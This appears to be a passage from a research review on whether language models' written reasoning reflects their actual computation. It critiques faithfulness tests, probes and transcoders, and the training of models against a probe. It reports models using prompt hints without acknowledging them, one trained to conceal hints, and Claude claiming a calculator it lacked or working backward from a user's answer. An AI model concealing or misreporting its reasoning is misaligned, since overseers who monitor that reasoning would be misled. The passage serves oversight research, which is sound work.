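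In each pair, a good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs where a test does this its *diagnosticity*. Random scoring would give 0.5. The table shows the results for the four tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced, with Qwen2.5-7B before the slash and Gemma-2-9B after it.

| Test | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
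|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable test, but it reliably beat chance in only five of eight cases, and never by much. The filler test correctly judged 82% of the fact-checking pairs in Qwen but only 28% in Gemma, so a test that works on one model may fail on another. No test reliably beat chance on the multi-step questions, which most resemble the reasoning people want to monitor.

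Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. In the main experiments, the explanations were synthetic texts rather than the models' own reasoning, and most were short, so cutting them could leave a meaningless fragment. The attempts to change the models' beliefs also did not always work. On the analogies, the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the model in fewer than half of the pairs, so low scores there are weak evidence against the tests.

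The tests did far worse when they recorded only whether the answer changed, instead of using the change in probability. For Qwen on fact checking, truncation scored 0.030 with the yes-or-no version and 0.752 with probabilities. Much of that gap must come from ties, which count as failures, because most answers change for both explanations or for neither. Even so, checking only for a different answer will miss many differences that show up in the probabilities.

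### Looking for concealment inside the network

Tests that use only a model's text and answers cannot locate a change within the network. In *Believe it or Not*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Singhal and Kumar looked for such a change inside Gemma 3 1B after reinforcement learning had taught it to exploit answer hints. The model answered 98% of multiple-choice questions correctly with a hint and 38% without one, but its reasoning looked plausible and never mentioned the hint.

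Singhal and Kumar used cross-layer transcoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce a model's internal computation from a small number of active features. The transcoders had been trained on the original Gemma. When the transcoders failed to reconstruct the new model's activations, Singhal and Kumar inferred that that model's training had added new computation.

Singhal and Kumar report that the new computation was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. They also found two features, one in layer 12 and one in layer 15, that were active on every tested prompt in the trained model and on none in the original, which made them candidates for a "hiding circuit". The pattern of reconstruction errors was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints (r = 0.971), which Singhal and Kumar regard as proof that the model conceals hints whatever their content.

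They also report a more important negative result. The signal specific to the hint was about a tenth as large as the total change from training, and they could not use the transcoders to distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in format.

This undercuts the claim of proof most directly. Suppose that the change from training has a large part that is the same for both kinds of hint, and a hint-specific part that varies a tenth as much. If the hint-specific parts for correct and incorrect hints had nothing in common, the correlation would still be

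1 / (1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99.

We would therefore expect a correlation of 0.971 from a shared change in format, whether or not the model has a general mechanism for concealment.

The "hiding circuit" is also in doubt, since a feature that is active on every prompt may only be responding to the new style of answer. To find out, researchers would have to disable it and check whether the model starts to mention hints. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, ran a test of this kind on a version of Qwen3-4B tuned for mathematics with reinforcement learning. Features specific to the tuned model reappeared when they repeated the analysis with different random seeds, but disabling those features had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random control of matched size.

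The finding about layers 20 to 23 is more defensible if it refers to the whole effect of training and not to concealment. Even then, a failed reconstruction may mean that old computation is handling unfamiliar activations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another weakness of the tool. In a small logic model with a known circuit, transcoders can replace a long chain of steps with a sum of short ones and still match the model's behavior. That substitution could hide a shift from stepwise computation to a direct path, which is the change a researcher studying rerouting needs to detect.

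It is also unclear whether this model's reasoning was bypassed. The drop from 98% to 38% shows that the hint drives the answer, but the model may still use the invented reasoning to get from the hint to its final answer. Zaman and Srivastava's other paper examined chains of thought that omit the hint and found that other measures rated many of them as faithful, including more than half in some models.

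### What a validated test would need

A model used to check a test must be known to have the property that the test claims to detect. It is easy to establish that the prompt contains the answer or that the reasoning omits the hint, but neither shows that the answer does not depend on the reasoning. Even the judgment that the reasoning omits the hint depends on how one checks. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same reasoning traces, and the measured faithfulness changed with the classifier.

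A test also needs a control model that has had the same training except for the part that causes the failure. Liu and colleagues' healthy copy is a reasonable attempt at this. For the hint-trained Gemma, a suitable control would be a copy that had the same reinforcement learning on questions without hints, and so picked up the same changes in format. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, by Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, shows how a test can mislead without controls. It examines a measure that tests whether a model holds the beliefs in its reasoning by making it unlearn the content of that reasoning. Unlearning irrelevant facts, or the same words in scrambled order, also produced substantial faithfulness scores.

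Most of this work doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which is how often a test flags sound reasoning. Liu and colleagues compare average scores but set no threshold for calling a trace unhealthy, so their results don't give this rate. It matters because decoupled traces may be rare. If one trace in 100 is decoupled, and a test catches 90% of decoupled traces but wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 traces.

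False alarms are likely on easy questions, which Liu and colleagues' tasks exclude. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything will score low on necessity even if its reasoning is an accurate account of how it reached the answer. Angdembay and colleagues found such an effect with a related measure, which removes one step at a time and records how much the answer's probability changes. Among correct answers, reasoning that people judged faithful averaged 0.230 on this measure, compared with 0.405 for reasoning they judged post-hoc. Over all answers, the measure ranked faithful reasoning above unfaithful reasoning only 34.9% of the time, so reversing its ranking would have been more accurate.

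The error rates apply only to the kind of questions used to measure them. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, examined the common practice of testing only questions that the model answered correctly, as Jia and Mu did with their edited steps. Let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit, and 0 otherwise. Let C be 1 if the original answer was correct. The score on correct answers minus the score on all answers is

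E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The two scores agree only if following edits is uncorrelated with answering correctly. For GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, leaving out the wrong answers raised the score by 7.4 percentage points. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of that increase. If experimenters keep only correct answers, a change in accuracy between two checkpoints could therefore look like a change in reliance.

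### Deliberate alteration and ordinary training

A test could meet all these requirements and still fail on models that nobody altered on purpose. Angdembay and colleagues give the most direct evidence. They asked seven open models, in nearly the same words Liu and colleagues used for their post-hoc model, to justify an answer stated in the prompt. Probes could distinguish this reasoning from genuine solutions in every model, but the probes gave no reliable signal on reasoning that people had judged unfaithful.

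Probes did somewhat better when trained on a less artificial case, in which the model switched from a wrong answer to the hinted one after being given a hint, and its reasoning did not mention the hint. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes ranked unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning 61.6% of the time among wrong answers, averaged over layers. The same training questions did not produce this result in Qwen-2.5-7B. The human labels are an imperfect standard, but the difference between the two kinds of training case suggests that a model instructed to rationalize is a poor stand-in for one that does so unprompted.

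The training method also affects how easily researchers can detect a planted behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often across methods. They then looked for the quirks with an "activation oracle", a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

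The oracle's average accuracy was 41.1% on the trained models, but only 10.8% on models that acquired the quirk through preference data in an otherwise normal post-training stage and 16.3% on students that learned it from another model's outputs. Retraining with the data in a different order made little difference in the one family where this was tested, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The study did not examine written reasoning, and its models had only about a billion parameters. However, one of its two base models was Gemma 3 1B, which Singhal and Kumar also used, and the results suggest that a change acquired in ordinary training would be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

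Boppana and colleagues could read DeepSeek-R1's answers to easy exam questions from its activations well before the text revealed them, although nobody had trained the model to settle its answers early. These naturally occurring traces would be a more realistic test of the necessity measure than a model with the answer in its prompt. But the ground truth would then come from a probe, which cannot show that the model ignores what it goes on to write.

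## Models that describe one method and use another

Editing a model's written reasoning can show whether the answer depends on the text, but it seldom shows how the network produces the answer when the answer doesn't depend on the text. To learn that, researchers have to identify the method the network uses and compare it with the one the text describes. The best-known comparison is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers traced how the model adds two numbers and then asked it how it had done so.

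### Two routes to 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate part of Claude's computation. They used it to build *attribution graphs*, which map how active features raise or lower one another's activations in producing a single output token. A graph describes the imitation rather than Claude itself, so they also suppressed or swapped features in Claude and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

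For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. In one, which estimates the size of the sum, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which finds the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

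The researchers then had Claude answer the same question in one word and asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this exchange contained the same set of features as before. Claude does combine 6 and 9, as it said, but the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of a carried 1.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 does seem to affect the model's answers. It was also active on a journal citation, where predicting the year 1995 amounts to adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. Swapping it for the feature that handles two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

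Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process that adjusts its weights. On this account, the model's explanation need not match its computation. Barez and colleagues list the case among the failures of chain-of-thought reasoning, but Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. The case shows that a model can fluently describe a method it did not use, but it doesn't show how the model would have computed the sum if it had written out the carrying first.

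### Genuine, invented and backward-worked steps

In three further cases, the reasoning does come before the answer. In one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it really did get its result from the square root of 64.

In another case, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It had no calculator, but it wrote that it was using one and gave a figure. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was apparently guessing. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method could have missed a computation, such as a bias towards the more likely digits.

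In the last case, the user said they had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. Claude's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing any of the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new answer. The same change in the square-root problem made the model second-guess itself, but it still gave the correct answer.

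The text presents 0.8 as a step toward the answer, but the model worked backward from the answer, 4, to get 0.8. The model may still have relied on 0.8 when it wrote the final answer, since multiplying the written 0.8 by 5 gives 4. The experiment traced where 0.8 came from but did not test whether the final 4 depended on it.

These cases are single prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues call them "existence proofs" and report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also knew what they were looking for in the cosine problems, and their method could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer. The cases show that one set of weights can produce similar-looking steps by calculating, guessing or working backwards from a suggestion.

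### Scoring the gap on three tasks

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a model's written reasoning doesn't match its computation. Their score, CoT-Interpretability Alignment (CIA), uses two binary indicators for a chosen strategy. B_CoT is 1 if the written reasoning shows the strategy, and B_INT is 1 if an interpretability tool, usually a linear probe, detects it inside the network. They applied the score to three tasks.

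| Task | Strategy | B_CoT = 1 if | B_INT = 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Answer by way of a linking entity | the text names that entity | a probe finds the entity in the hidden states |
| Misleading hints | Use the answer that the user suggests | a judging model finds a sign of the hint in the text | a probe detects that the hint influenced the answer |
| Two-digit multiplication | Add the two written partial products | the written products add up to the written answer | a probe detects that the sum comes from those products |

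One of the two-hop questions asks for the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse. The linking entity is Justin Bieber, and the answer is Pattie Mallette.

The multiplication labels come from an answer-intervention, which changes a number the model has written and checks whether its final answer changes to match. To multiply 47 by 23, a model following the required layout writes 3 × 47 = 141 and 20 × 47 = 940, then adds them to get 1081. If the experimenters change 141 to 146 before the model writes the sum, an answer of 1086 shows that the model used the written number. Hong and colleagues take an answer of 1081 to mean that it recalled the product from memory. They tested each partial product once and labeled a solution as using the written steps if the sum followed either change. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the hidden state just before the sum.

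The label "recalled" is too strong for the second group as a whole. The layout puts "3 × 47" next to the altered number, so a model could recompute the product without showing the work. The model writes each partial product twice, so an unedited copy may preserve the original sum, as in Kang and colleagues' three-digit additions. The group also includes sums that match neither 1086 nor 1081.

Let n₁₁ be the share of cases in which both indicators are 1, n₁₀ the share in which only the internal one is, n₀₁ the share in which only the text shows the strategy, and n₀₀ the share in which neither does. The score is a macro-averaged F1:

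CIA = ½ [ 2n₁₁ / (2n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁) + 2n₀₀ / (2n₀₀ + n₁₀ + n₀₁) ].

Perfect agreement gives a score of 1. For Qwen3-8B on multiplication, the two fractions are 0.79 and 0.39, so the score is 0.59. The table gives the four shares in percent.

| Task | Model | Both | Internal only | Text only | Neither | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 38.4 | 0.467 |
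| Two-hop | Qwen3-8B | 11.1 | 0.1 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 0.511 |
| Two-hop | Gemma 2 9B | 16.4 | 0.0 | 54.3 | 29.3 | 0.448 |
| Hints | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 27.0 | 4.6 | 57.6 | 0.595 |
| Hints | Qwen3-8B | 3.7 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 77.2 | 0.586 |
| Hints | Gemma 2 9B | 9.0 | 29.9 | 2.0 | 59.1 | 0.574 |
| Multiplication | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 26.2 | 7.9 | 53.7 | 0.587 |
| Multiplication | Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 7.9 | 23.6 | 10.2 | 0.590 |
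| Multiplication | Gemma 2 9B | 54.4 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 23.8 | 0.759 |

The scores range from 0.448 to 0.759, but they are not percentages of agreement. Qwen3-8B has almost the same score on hints as on multiplication, although its indicators agree in 81% of cases on hints and only 69% on multiplication. Chance alone would also produce a score above zero. If Llama's two indicators on the two-hop questions had the same frequencies but were unrelated, its score would be about 0.49, slightly above its actual score.

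### What counts as a mismatch

On the two-hop questions, the usual mismatch was a linking entity that appeared in the text but that the probe did not detect. Hong and colleagues infer that the models reached the answer by a shortcut. However, the probe is applied to the last token of the subject's name ("Hailey Bieber"), in the question and again in the first written step. The model must have computed "Justin Bieber" to write it, but may have done so a token or two after the probed one, and could then use the name from its own text. The mismatch may therefore reflect where the probe was applied rather than how the model found the answer.

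A yes-or-no indicator also fits this task poorly. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they found a route through Texas and a direct link from Dallas to Austin, both active at once. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer Sacramento, so the route through Texas affected the answer.

On the hint questions, Llama and Gemma most often used the hint without acknowledging it in their written reasoning. Of the hints that the probe had marked as influential, Llama acknowledged only 29% and Gemma only 23%. The hint rarely influenced Qwen3, so it had few unacknowledged uses.

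In the opposite mismatch on this task, the text shows the hint but the probe finds no influence from it. This can happen even when the text is accurate, because the judging model counted any sign that a model had noticed the hint, even to reject it. Asked for the price of one lemon when five cost $2.00, Qwen3 calculated $0.40 and added that the user's suggestion of $0.10 was incorrect. The judge counted this as showing the hint, so if the probe finds no influence in such a case, the score treats a true remark as a disagreement between text and computation.

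In multiplication, the most common mismatch for Qwen3 and Gemma was a correct sum that, according to the probe, did not come from the written products. This is the case closest to decoupling, because the written working looks flawless. Llama's most common mismatch was adding the written products incorrectly, as Qwen3 did in one example when it gave 558 + 4340 as 4858 instead of 4898. Readers can see this kind of error, so Llama's low score on this task reflects its poor addition more than any hidden method.

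Hong and colleagues also ran the multiplication test on Qwen3-14B. It got 80.5% of the products right, compared with 76.3% for Qwen3-8B, but its sums followed an altered partial product in only 45.6% of cases, compared with 66.3% for the smaller model. By contrast, Qwen3-14B followed nearly every edit in Xin's box-swap task. The model evidently depends much more on its written steps when it has no other way to solve a problem.

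### How far to trust the probes

Errors in the probes limit how reliable the score is. On held-out data, the probes were 83–91% accurate, with an F1 of 0.75–0.95 for detecting the strategy, so even a perfectly aligned model would probably score below 1.

The multiplication probe might have learned to recognize easy problems rather than whether the model used its written steps. To check, Hong and colleagues compared wrong answers where the model had followed the written products with right answers where it had ignored them. The probe gave the first group higher average scores, 0.585 against 0.340 in Qwen3 and 0.595 against 0.496 in Gemma. This is evidence that the probe doesn't simply recognize easy problems, though the gap in Gemma is small.

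An independent tool gave weaker support. It measures the model's attention to the partial products while the model writes the sum. Its results matched those of the corruption test in 78% of cases for Gemma, 73% for Llama and 65% for Qwen3. Labeling every Qwen3 solution "used the written steps" would have matched about as often, since 66% of them had that label.

A probe can also pick up the text itself. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had DeepSeek-14B reread its own analyses of insecure code and trained probes to detect whether they contained certain steps, such as tracing the flow of data. The probes did very well, but classifiers given only the words did about as well. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was also no greater on the model's own analyses than on those of a larger model. A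 similar test for multiplication would compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the digits the model had seen and written. If the classifier matched the probe, the probe's success would reveal little about the model's computation.

### Training the report or the computation

Hong and colleagues then used the score as a training signal. For each prompt they sampled 16 responses and gave each one the reward

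r = accuracy + 1(B_CoT = B_INT),

where the second term is 1 if the indicators agree and 0 otherwise. They tried three methods. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on responses whose indicators agree, whether or not the answer is right. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer high-reward responses over low-reward ones. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, compares each response with the average of its group. The table shows the best result for each model and task.

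| Task | Model | Best method | CIA before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | Llama 3.1 8B | Rejection sampling | 0.467 → 0.587 | 20.0% → 26.9% |
| Two-hop | Qwen3-8B | Rejection sampling | 0.511 → 0.712 | 27.4% → 26.8% |
| Two-hop | Gemma 2 9B | Rejection sampling | 0.448 → 0.689 | 32.9% → 33.2% |
| Hints | Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 0.595 → 0.689 | 69.7% → 69.0% |
| Hints | Qwen3-8B | DPO | 0.586 → 0.707 | 80.8% → 80.3% |
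| Hints | Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 0.574 → 0.729 | 74.9% → 73.4% |
| Multiplication | Llama 3.1 8B | Rejection sampling | 0.587 → 0.692 | 34.7% → 46.0% |
| Multiplication | Qwen3-8B | DPO | 0.590 → 0.678 | 76.3% → 84.7% |
| Multiplication | Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 0.759 → 0.870 | 62.9% → 78.8% |

GRPO usually helped less and lowered Llama's multiplication score to 0.521. Rewarding accuracy alone left alignment near or below its starting level.

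A higher score can come from a change in the text or a change in the network. To separate the two, Hong and colleagues followed individual cases through DPO training in Qwen3-8B. In multiplication, the largest shift (7.6% of cases) was from correct sums that did not use the written products to correct sums that did, so the model had changed how it computed. On hints, the largest shift (8.2%) was that the model stopped mentioning a hint that had not influenced it. On two-hop questions, it was that the model stopped naming linking entities that the probe could not find (21.0%). Hong and colleagues conclude that in the hint and two-hop tasks the model had changed what it reported.

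The multiplication result matters most for rerouting. The layout determines nearly every character of a correct solution, so the written solution to 47 × 23 looks the same before and after training. If the result holds, training changed the computation without changing the text. In this case, it moved the computation closer to the written steps because the reward favored that.

The gains transferred only between the two tasks where the report had changed. In Qwen3 and Gemma, training on two-hop questions raised the hint score by 0.09–0.17, and training on hints raised the two-hop score by 0.09–0.10. Training on multiplication raised the other scores by at most 0.03, and training on either of the other tasks changed the multiplication score by between −0.02 and +0.04. Reporting a computation and following a written procedure thus appear to be separate skills. The transfer may instead have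 occurred because both tasks taught the model to claim less, which would raise either score.

Some of the changed reports are improvements. Before training, Llama wrote that PopCap Games had developed the game *Plane Crazy*, while the probe found the correct developer, InnerWorkings, in the model's hidden states. After training, Llama wrote InnerWorkings, and its final answer stayed the same.

Other changes are less clearly improvements. A model scores higher if it stops mentioning hints it has rejected, but the reader learns less. In an example about preschoolers learning a forward roll, Llama answered correctly before training and didn't mention the user's wrong suggestion. After training, it mentioned the suggestion and adopted it. Hong and colleagues present this as a change in reporting, although the answer changed too.

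Jia and colleagues also found that training could make a model rely more on its written reasoning to compute its answers. They gave a model arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so always following the hints would earn about 75% accuracy. They then modified reinforcement learning to favor information that flowed through the written reasoning. After this training, the model mentioned hints more often and followed wrong ones less often. When they perturbed the hints, they found that more of the answer now depended on the written reasoning, so the training had changed more than how often the model mentioned hints.

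Researchers can also train a model's reports directly, without changing how it does the task. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to predict how removing part of the input would change their output. Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score rose from 8.1% to 63.8%. This training avoids the problem in the 36 + 59 case, where the model had presumably learned its explanation from human descriptions of addition. But Llama also reached 58.1% when it learned to explain Qwen3-8B, so most of its success did not require special access to its own workings.

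### Whether training only satisfied the probe

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the probe supplied both the reward and the score, so a model could have learned to produce hidden states that the probe classifies as "using the written steps" without using them. Their main response to this concern is a causal check that does not involve the probe's classification. In multiplication, they replaced the partial products with wrong values and counted how often the output changed. Among the cases whose label had improved, the output changed 29.0% of the time before training and 72.0% afterwards, averaged over the three models.

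For the other two tasks, they expected no change in the computation, since training was only supposed to alter the report. On two-hop questions, they used a form of activation patching, replacing the hidden state of the linking entity with that of another entity. This changed 61.2% of outputs before training and 64.5% afterwards. On hint questions, removing the hint changed 59.5% of outputs before training and 62.7% afterwards.

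The jump from 29% to 72% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hong and colleagues used the probe to select problems whose label had moved in the right direction. Such a selection can create a jump by itself. Suppose a model used its written products on a random half of the problems each time it ran. If someone picked the problems that went from "not used" to "used" between two runs, the rate among those problems would rise from 0% to 100% without any training.

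The rate on the whole test set is a fairer measure because it involves no selection. Hong and colleagues report the same pattern there, but with smaller changes. Their own figures imply a small change. If 7.6% of Qwen3's problems moved to the written route and the rate rose by 43 points on those alone, the overall rate would rise by only about 3 points. The check also counts any change in the output, even if the new sum doesn't follow from the altered product, so some of the rise could come from the alteration disrupting the model's calculation.

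Better accuracy in multiplication could mean that the model changed its method, since adding the correct products is more reliable than recalling the answer. Or the model may have only learned to add without mistakes, since the reward favored correct sums whenever the probe indicated that the model was using the products. The attention measure, which was not used in training, improved for all three models. But it rose by only 0.028 for Qwen3 under DPO, the model for which it was least informative.

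The evidence suggests that in multiplication, the training did more than satisfy the probe. It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from a real change in the model's method. A cleaner experiment would run the corruption test on every problem before and after training, with several samples of each, and count only the sums that follow from the altered number.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

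Most of the evidence that models misreport their methods comes from a simpler test that needs no access to activations. An experimenter asks a model the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, the experimenter checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on the new question, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the chosen answers and never mentioned the pattern.

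In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer open reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged hints based on consistency only 35.5% of the time.

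A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning sections but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their output. Final answers may also omit the hint simply because they are short and leave out most of what the reasoning considered.

Hong and colleagues found a similar gap when they turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode. When the probe detected that a hint had influenced the answer, the model acknowledged the hint somewhere in its full output in 91–93% of cases, but in its final answer in only 24–41%. The model also discussed the hint in its long reasoning in about two thirds of all cases, including many in which the probe found no influence, so a mention is not good evidence that the model used the hint. These frequent mentions lowered the CIA score from 0.586 to 0.352.

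Models could follow all these hints without any work. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports tests on eleven models with hints they had to decode first, for instance by evaluating an expression in modular arithmetic. For every model and every type of complex hint, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it was at most 30%. This held even where the model could have decoded the hint without writing anything, so the need to write out the decoding cannot be the only reason models mentioned the hints. The paper conjectures that models learned to do so in post-training, and warns that they could stop if developers trained them against a monitor.

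### When an unmentioned hint acts through the text

Zaman and Srivastava object to the usual conclusion from these tests. They argue that a hint test measures whether a model reports one known influence, which is useful to know but different from whether the reasoning reflects the computation. Any short text must leave out most of what a network does, so an account that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. The hint may still have shaped the steps the model wrote.

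Their own hint tests reproduced the bleak result in three small models, where at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that counted as unfaithful under the test. But the hint also had an indirect effect through that reasoning, and the balance between direct and indirect effects depended on how they presented the hint. When the prompt's metadata stated the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. When black squares marked the correct options in the examples, most of the effect ran through the written reasoning. The reasoning both supported the hinted option and made the other options less likely.

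The pattern partly held in larger models. Llama 3.3 70B again showed an indirect effect. Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length, showed one with the professor hint on one of two question sets. With the metadata hint, its indirect effect was negative, meaning that the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely, while the hint made that answer more likely through other routes.

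The claim that silence is mere incompleteness also rests on a measure called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k reasoning samples mentions the hint. If n sampled responses switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint,

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 10 such responses, 2 of which mention the hint, faithful@4 is 1 − 70/210, or about 0.67. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, the measure came close to 0.9 at k = 16. It hardly rose for the black squares and metadata hints in the small models.

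This is weaker support than it seems, because a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its responses would also reach 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint, but random mentions could also produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one if the model mentioned one type of hint 13% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. Even with the first type, someone who read a single response would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

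The language model used to detect mentions of the hint also produced many false positives, since only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. This problem affects the evidence from direct and indirect effects less, because an experimenter can measure those effects whether or not the text mentions the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues concede that hint tests may overstate the problem, but insist that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. The two positions are compatible because a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning without readers being able to detect it. In the example where Claude worked backward to a cosine, if the model did multiply its written 0.8 by 5, the user's suggested answer influenced the conclusion entirely through the written reasoning, but someone who saw only that reasoning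 would have thought the 0.8 was calculated.

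## The same reasoning read by successive training checkpoints

If fine-tuning can change a model's computation, tests of reliance should give different results before and after it. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) found early evidence that they do in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), US medical licensing questions (MedQA) or commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA). They then tested each version on all three sets and on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. The medical and commonsense training data contained only questions and answers. The mathematics data also contained worked steps, because training on answers alone had not made the models more accurate.

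Lobo and colleagues adapted Lanham and colleagues' truncation, filler and paraphrase tests to score each chain of thought separately. Under truncation, if the model's final answer first appeared after step i of N, they counted i/N of the chain as faithful. To limit the number of runs, they intervened only after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps and recorded how often the answer matched the one given after the full reasoning. They took frequent matches as a sign of less faithful reasoning under truncation and filler, but of more faithful reasoning under paraphrase.

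They report that faithfulness fell on average across the four sets, mainly in Llama after training on MedQA or CosmosQA. Llama's answers then stayed the same more often than before under truncation and filler, but less often on average under paraphrasing. The two GPT models changed little.

These scores don't show that Llama had begun to compute its answers differently, because its text had changed too. On a MedQA question about a painful eye, the original model went through the patient's history in six distinct steps. The version trained on CosmosQA wrote ten steps, all saying in different words that the patient's pain and blurry vision needed immediate attention. Cutting such a chain after step 2 removes almost no information, so the answer should stay the same even if the model uses its text exactly as it did before. In a word problem about a wheat trader, a fine-tuned Llama wrote "He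 must have sold 29 bags" over and over. Any reader would notice this deterioration, but not a change in computation that left the text intact.

Another possible explanation is the training data. A model trained to answer without written steps may need them less, so its answers would match more often when the reasoning is truncated, but it might still follow the steps when they are present. The paraphrase result also fits poorly with a model that ignores its reasoning, since rewording ignored text should not change the answer.

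An experimenter has to give both versions of a model the same text to separate a change in how it writes from a change in how it reads.

### One trace, three readers

Dalton did this with the checkpoints from after each of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's three post-training stages: SFT (supervised fine-tuning on example answers), DPO (learning from preferences) and reinforcement learning, which produced the final checkpoint.

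The task was to add two numbers of two, four or six digits, so the experimenter knows every intermediate value. In column i, counted from the right, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits and cᵢ the incoming carry. Then

rᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ,

the column's digit in the answer is rᵢ mod 10, and the carry into the next column is rᵢ / 10 rounded down.

Dalton first compared immediate answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning.

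| Checkpoint | Problems | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 |
| DPO | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 |
| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 |

Only the final checkpoint's gain was statistically significant. The rows cover different problems because Dalton left out any that a checkpoint did not finish within 2,048 tokens. The final checkpoint often did not stop writing, so only 63 of its 128 six-digit problems remained.

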